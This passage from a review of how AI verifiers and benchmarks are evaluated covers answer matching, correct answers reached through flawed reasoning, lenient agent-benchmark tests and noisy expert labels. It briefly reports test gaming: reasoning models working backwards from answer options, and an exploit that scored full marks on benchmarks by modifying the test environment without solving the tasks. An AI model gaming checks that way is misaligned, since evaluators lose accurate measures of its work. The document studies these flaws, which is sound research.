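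One remedy is to withhold the options and grade free answers by meaning. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model answers in its own words, and a second model compares the answer with the reference. Even small models used as graders agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with one another. Multiple-choice scores and the verdicts of models that judged without the reference both agreed poorly with human grading. Several models' rankings changed when they had to answer freely. Because the grading model sees the reference, its success is not evidence that it could verify answers without one.

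*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, presenting the questions in five ways. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to a model's performance as long as it reasoned only before it saw the options. Models allowed to reason afterwards as well could work backwards from the options.

Answer format affects comparisons between subjects. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped more with mathematics and logic than with specialist and everyday knowledge. But all their knowledge tasks, and no others, were multiple choice, so the difference may come partly from the format. A generator that picks from a list already does some of the verifier's work, because it has to recognise the right answer among the options. It also makes some lucky guesses, which count as correct even when the verifier rightly rejects the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues' study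 has the same limitation, since mathematics was its only subject without multiple-choice questions.

### The final answer or the full solution

Zhou and colleagues showed the verifier the generator's whole solution, while Lu and colleagues describe giving their verifier the problem and the solver's answer. A verifier that sees only a final answer usually has to solve the problem again and compare results. One that sees the whole solution can look for a faulty step instead, which may take less skill.

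Seeing the working can also mislead a verifier. In the earlier example about picking prime numbers, Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's wrong but consistent solution. If it had seen only the final answer, it might have solved the problem correctly and noticed that the answers differed.

Full solutions also reveal the generator's writing style and whether it ran out of space, so a verifier can use clues unrelated to the mathematics. An experimenter could measure the net effect of the working by showing a verifier the same candidates with and without it and calculating the change in r − f, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts.

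### Correct answers marked wrong

Lu and colleagues graded boxed answers by exact match with the key, except on puzzles with several valid solutions, where they checked answers against the puzzle's rules. Exact matching can reject 0.5 when the key is 1/2. To reduce such errors, Zhou and colleagues used Math-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical answers, and added a language model as a second grader.

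These errors make a good verifier look worse than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, but the key marks 5 of those 50 wrong. A perfect verifier accepts all 50, so its measured precision is 0.90 and it appears to accept 9 per cent of wrong answers. Its measured gain is 0.45 instead of 0.50. A verifier that rejected every right answer written as a decimal could get a perfect score, because the key would mark those answers wrong too. A verifier trained on labels from such a key could learn to reject them.

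### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Grading only the final answer also gives credit to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed work. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions from Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models step by step for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The checkers ignored minor slips that did not affect the answer.

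In one problem, the model had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The sum is about 3.85, and the model calculated 3.32, but its answer of 3 was still right because both numbers have the same whole-number part. In another, Llama-3.1-70B described seven steps for solving an AIME problem without carrying out any of them, then gave the correct answer, 245. It may have memorised the answer.

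Wang and colleagues found correct answers with flawed reasoning more often on harder problems, and more often from the general-purpose Llama models than from the Qwen models trained for mathematics. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a lower rate of them on AIME than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Brown and colleagues had found sound reasoning behind over 90 per cent of the correct answers they read, but those were mostly answers to school arithmetic problems, so the two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues also counted a solution as flawed if it skipped a step, so some of the flawed solutions may have been terse rather than wrong.

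Drawing more samples did not solve the problem of right answers reached through faulty reasoning, and pass@k was affected most. With many attempts at each AIME problem, the accuracy of the solutions that a reward model picked was far below pass@k. This selection shortfall was much smaller when only solutions with sound reasoning counted. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a question only through faulty reasoning, once in a hundred attempts. Pass@100 still counts the question as solved 63 per cent of the time, and a verifier that correctly rejects the faulty solution adds to the shortfall. Part of the shortfall measured with final-answer keys is therefore not caused by poor selection.

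Verifiers may not be good enough to make this distinction anyway. Wang and colleagues collected 453 solutions and asked GPT-4o and two large open models to identify those that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning. All three did poorly, but they answered only true or false, and newer models that reason at length might do better.

### Test suites that accept wrong solutions

Programming benchmarks grade solutions with tests, which sometimes reject valid solutions or accept wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid solutions. The developers discarded 68.3 per cent of the tasks for various reasons, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that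 accepted wrong solutions.

Zhang and colleagues then audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks for AI agents. They ran each verifier on attempts whose correctness they already knew, such as the reference solution, the same solution with a step missing, and no work at all. The table gives the faults they confirmed. It covers the tasks on which the reference solution ran properly, except for Agents' Last Exam, where it covers all the tasks they audited.

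| Benchmark | Tasks | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept an attempt that falls just short; on 23 more, doing nothing earns full marks |
| DeepSWE (software) | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with a block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas (use of tools) | 500 | 72 get different verdicts on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
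| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 33 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science (science) | 39 | 3 accept a defective result |

One grading program in Agents' Last Exam checked five totals in a set of processed transactions but not which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to an "unknown customer". Most of the faults in the grading programs made them too lenient. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, and the judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5 per cent off, but on 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4 per cent off, and on 40 it accepted numbers that were 6 per cent off.

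The researchers constructed the attempts to probe for weaknesses, so these figures count tasks with a fault, not wrong grades given to real agents. An agent may never leave out the step that a test fails to check, but a system trained to pass the tests might find such weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 per cent on three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving any tasks. It worked because the agent could modify the environment in which the tests ran.

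A lenient answer key can also make a worse verifier look better. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts are correct and the official tests pass those and 10 wrong ones. A perfect verifier accepts only the 40, so it appears to reject a fifth of the correct attempts. A verifier that makes the same mistakes as the tests accepts all 50 and appears perfect. The measured gain is 0.50 for both, but the true gain is 0.60 for the perfect verifier and 0.40 for the other. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by using as labels only the official verdicts that had survived the audit. Even so, the verifiers that their system wrote erred mainly by being too strict, whereas the official tests were too lenient, and they accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

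### Work without an answer key

Much research has no answer key, and experimenters use expert opinion instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experts preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

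The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the label on 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller would agree with the label 77 per cent of the time. Random choice would agree half the time, so the verification gain is 10 percentage points for the model and an estimated 27 for the researchers.

It is uncertain whether Fable 5 did better than guessing. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs, and the best of 19 independent guessers would on average score about 60 per cent, about the same as Fable 5. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 to 60 per cent with more reasoning effort, which suggests that its result was more than luck. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain their results.

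Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the research question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies it got about 4 of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

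A reader objected in a comment on *TASTE* that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. With more time, both might have judged better, and the difference between them could have grown or shrunk.

### What disagreement does to the gap

Expert disagreement makes differences between judges look smaller. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 77 per cent implies that q is 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match only 87 per cent of the labels. A judge with a true accuracy of t would match a share

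t × q + (1 − t) × (1 − q)

A model that matches 60 per cent of the labels therefore has a true accuracy of about 64 per cent. The experts' true lead over the model is 23 points, while the measured lead is 17.

The effect is much stronger with noisier labels. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers in TASTE agreed only 53 per cent of the time on proposals for the same question. On the same assumptions, a perfect judge would match 62 per cent of such labels, and a true lead of 23 points would appear as less than 6 points. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students compared model-written proposals with ones derived from published papers, and were unanimous on only 5 to 12 per cent of pairs. If each could choose a win, a loss or a tie, random choices would be unanimous on 11 per cent of pairs.

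Baig and colleagues raised agreement by keeping only confident judgements with a clear difference in score. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the close decisions, so the results provide little evidence of how well models or experts would handle them. The calculation above also assumes that experts make independent mistakes. If they share a mistaken preference, they will agree with one another, and a model with better judgement will score lower than one that copies them.

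Instructions can affect a model's score as much as labels can. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge if research proposals are sound. Under a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the rejection rate for unsound proposals to 55.6 per cent but lowered the acceptance rate for sound ones to 74.4 per cent. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.65, so testing with only the standard prompt would have made the model look little better than chance.

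Another approach would be to score judgements against experimental results instead of expert labels, so that a model isn't penalised for disagreeing with experts who are wrong. But this would work only for questions an experiment can settle, which excludes part of what the researchers in TASTE had to judge, such as whether a problem is worth studying.
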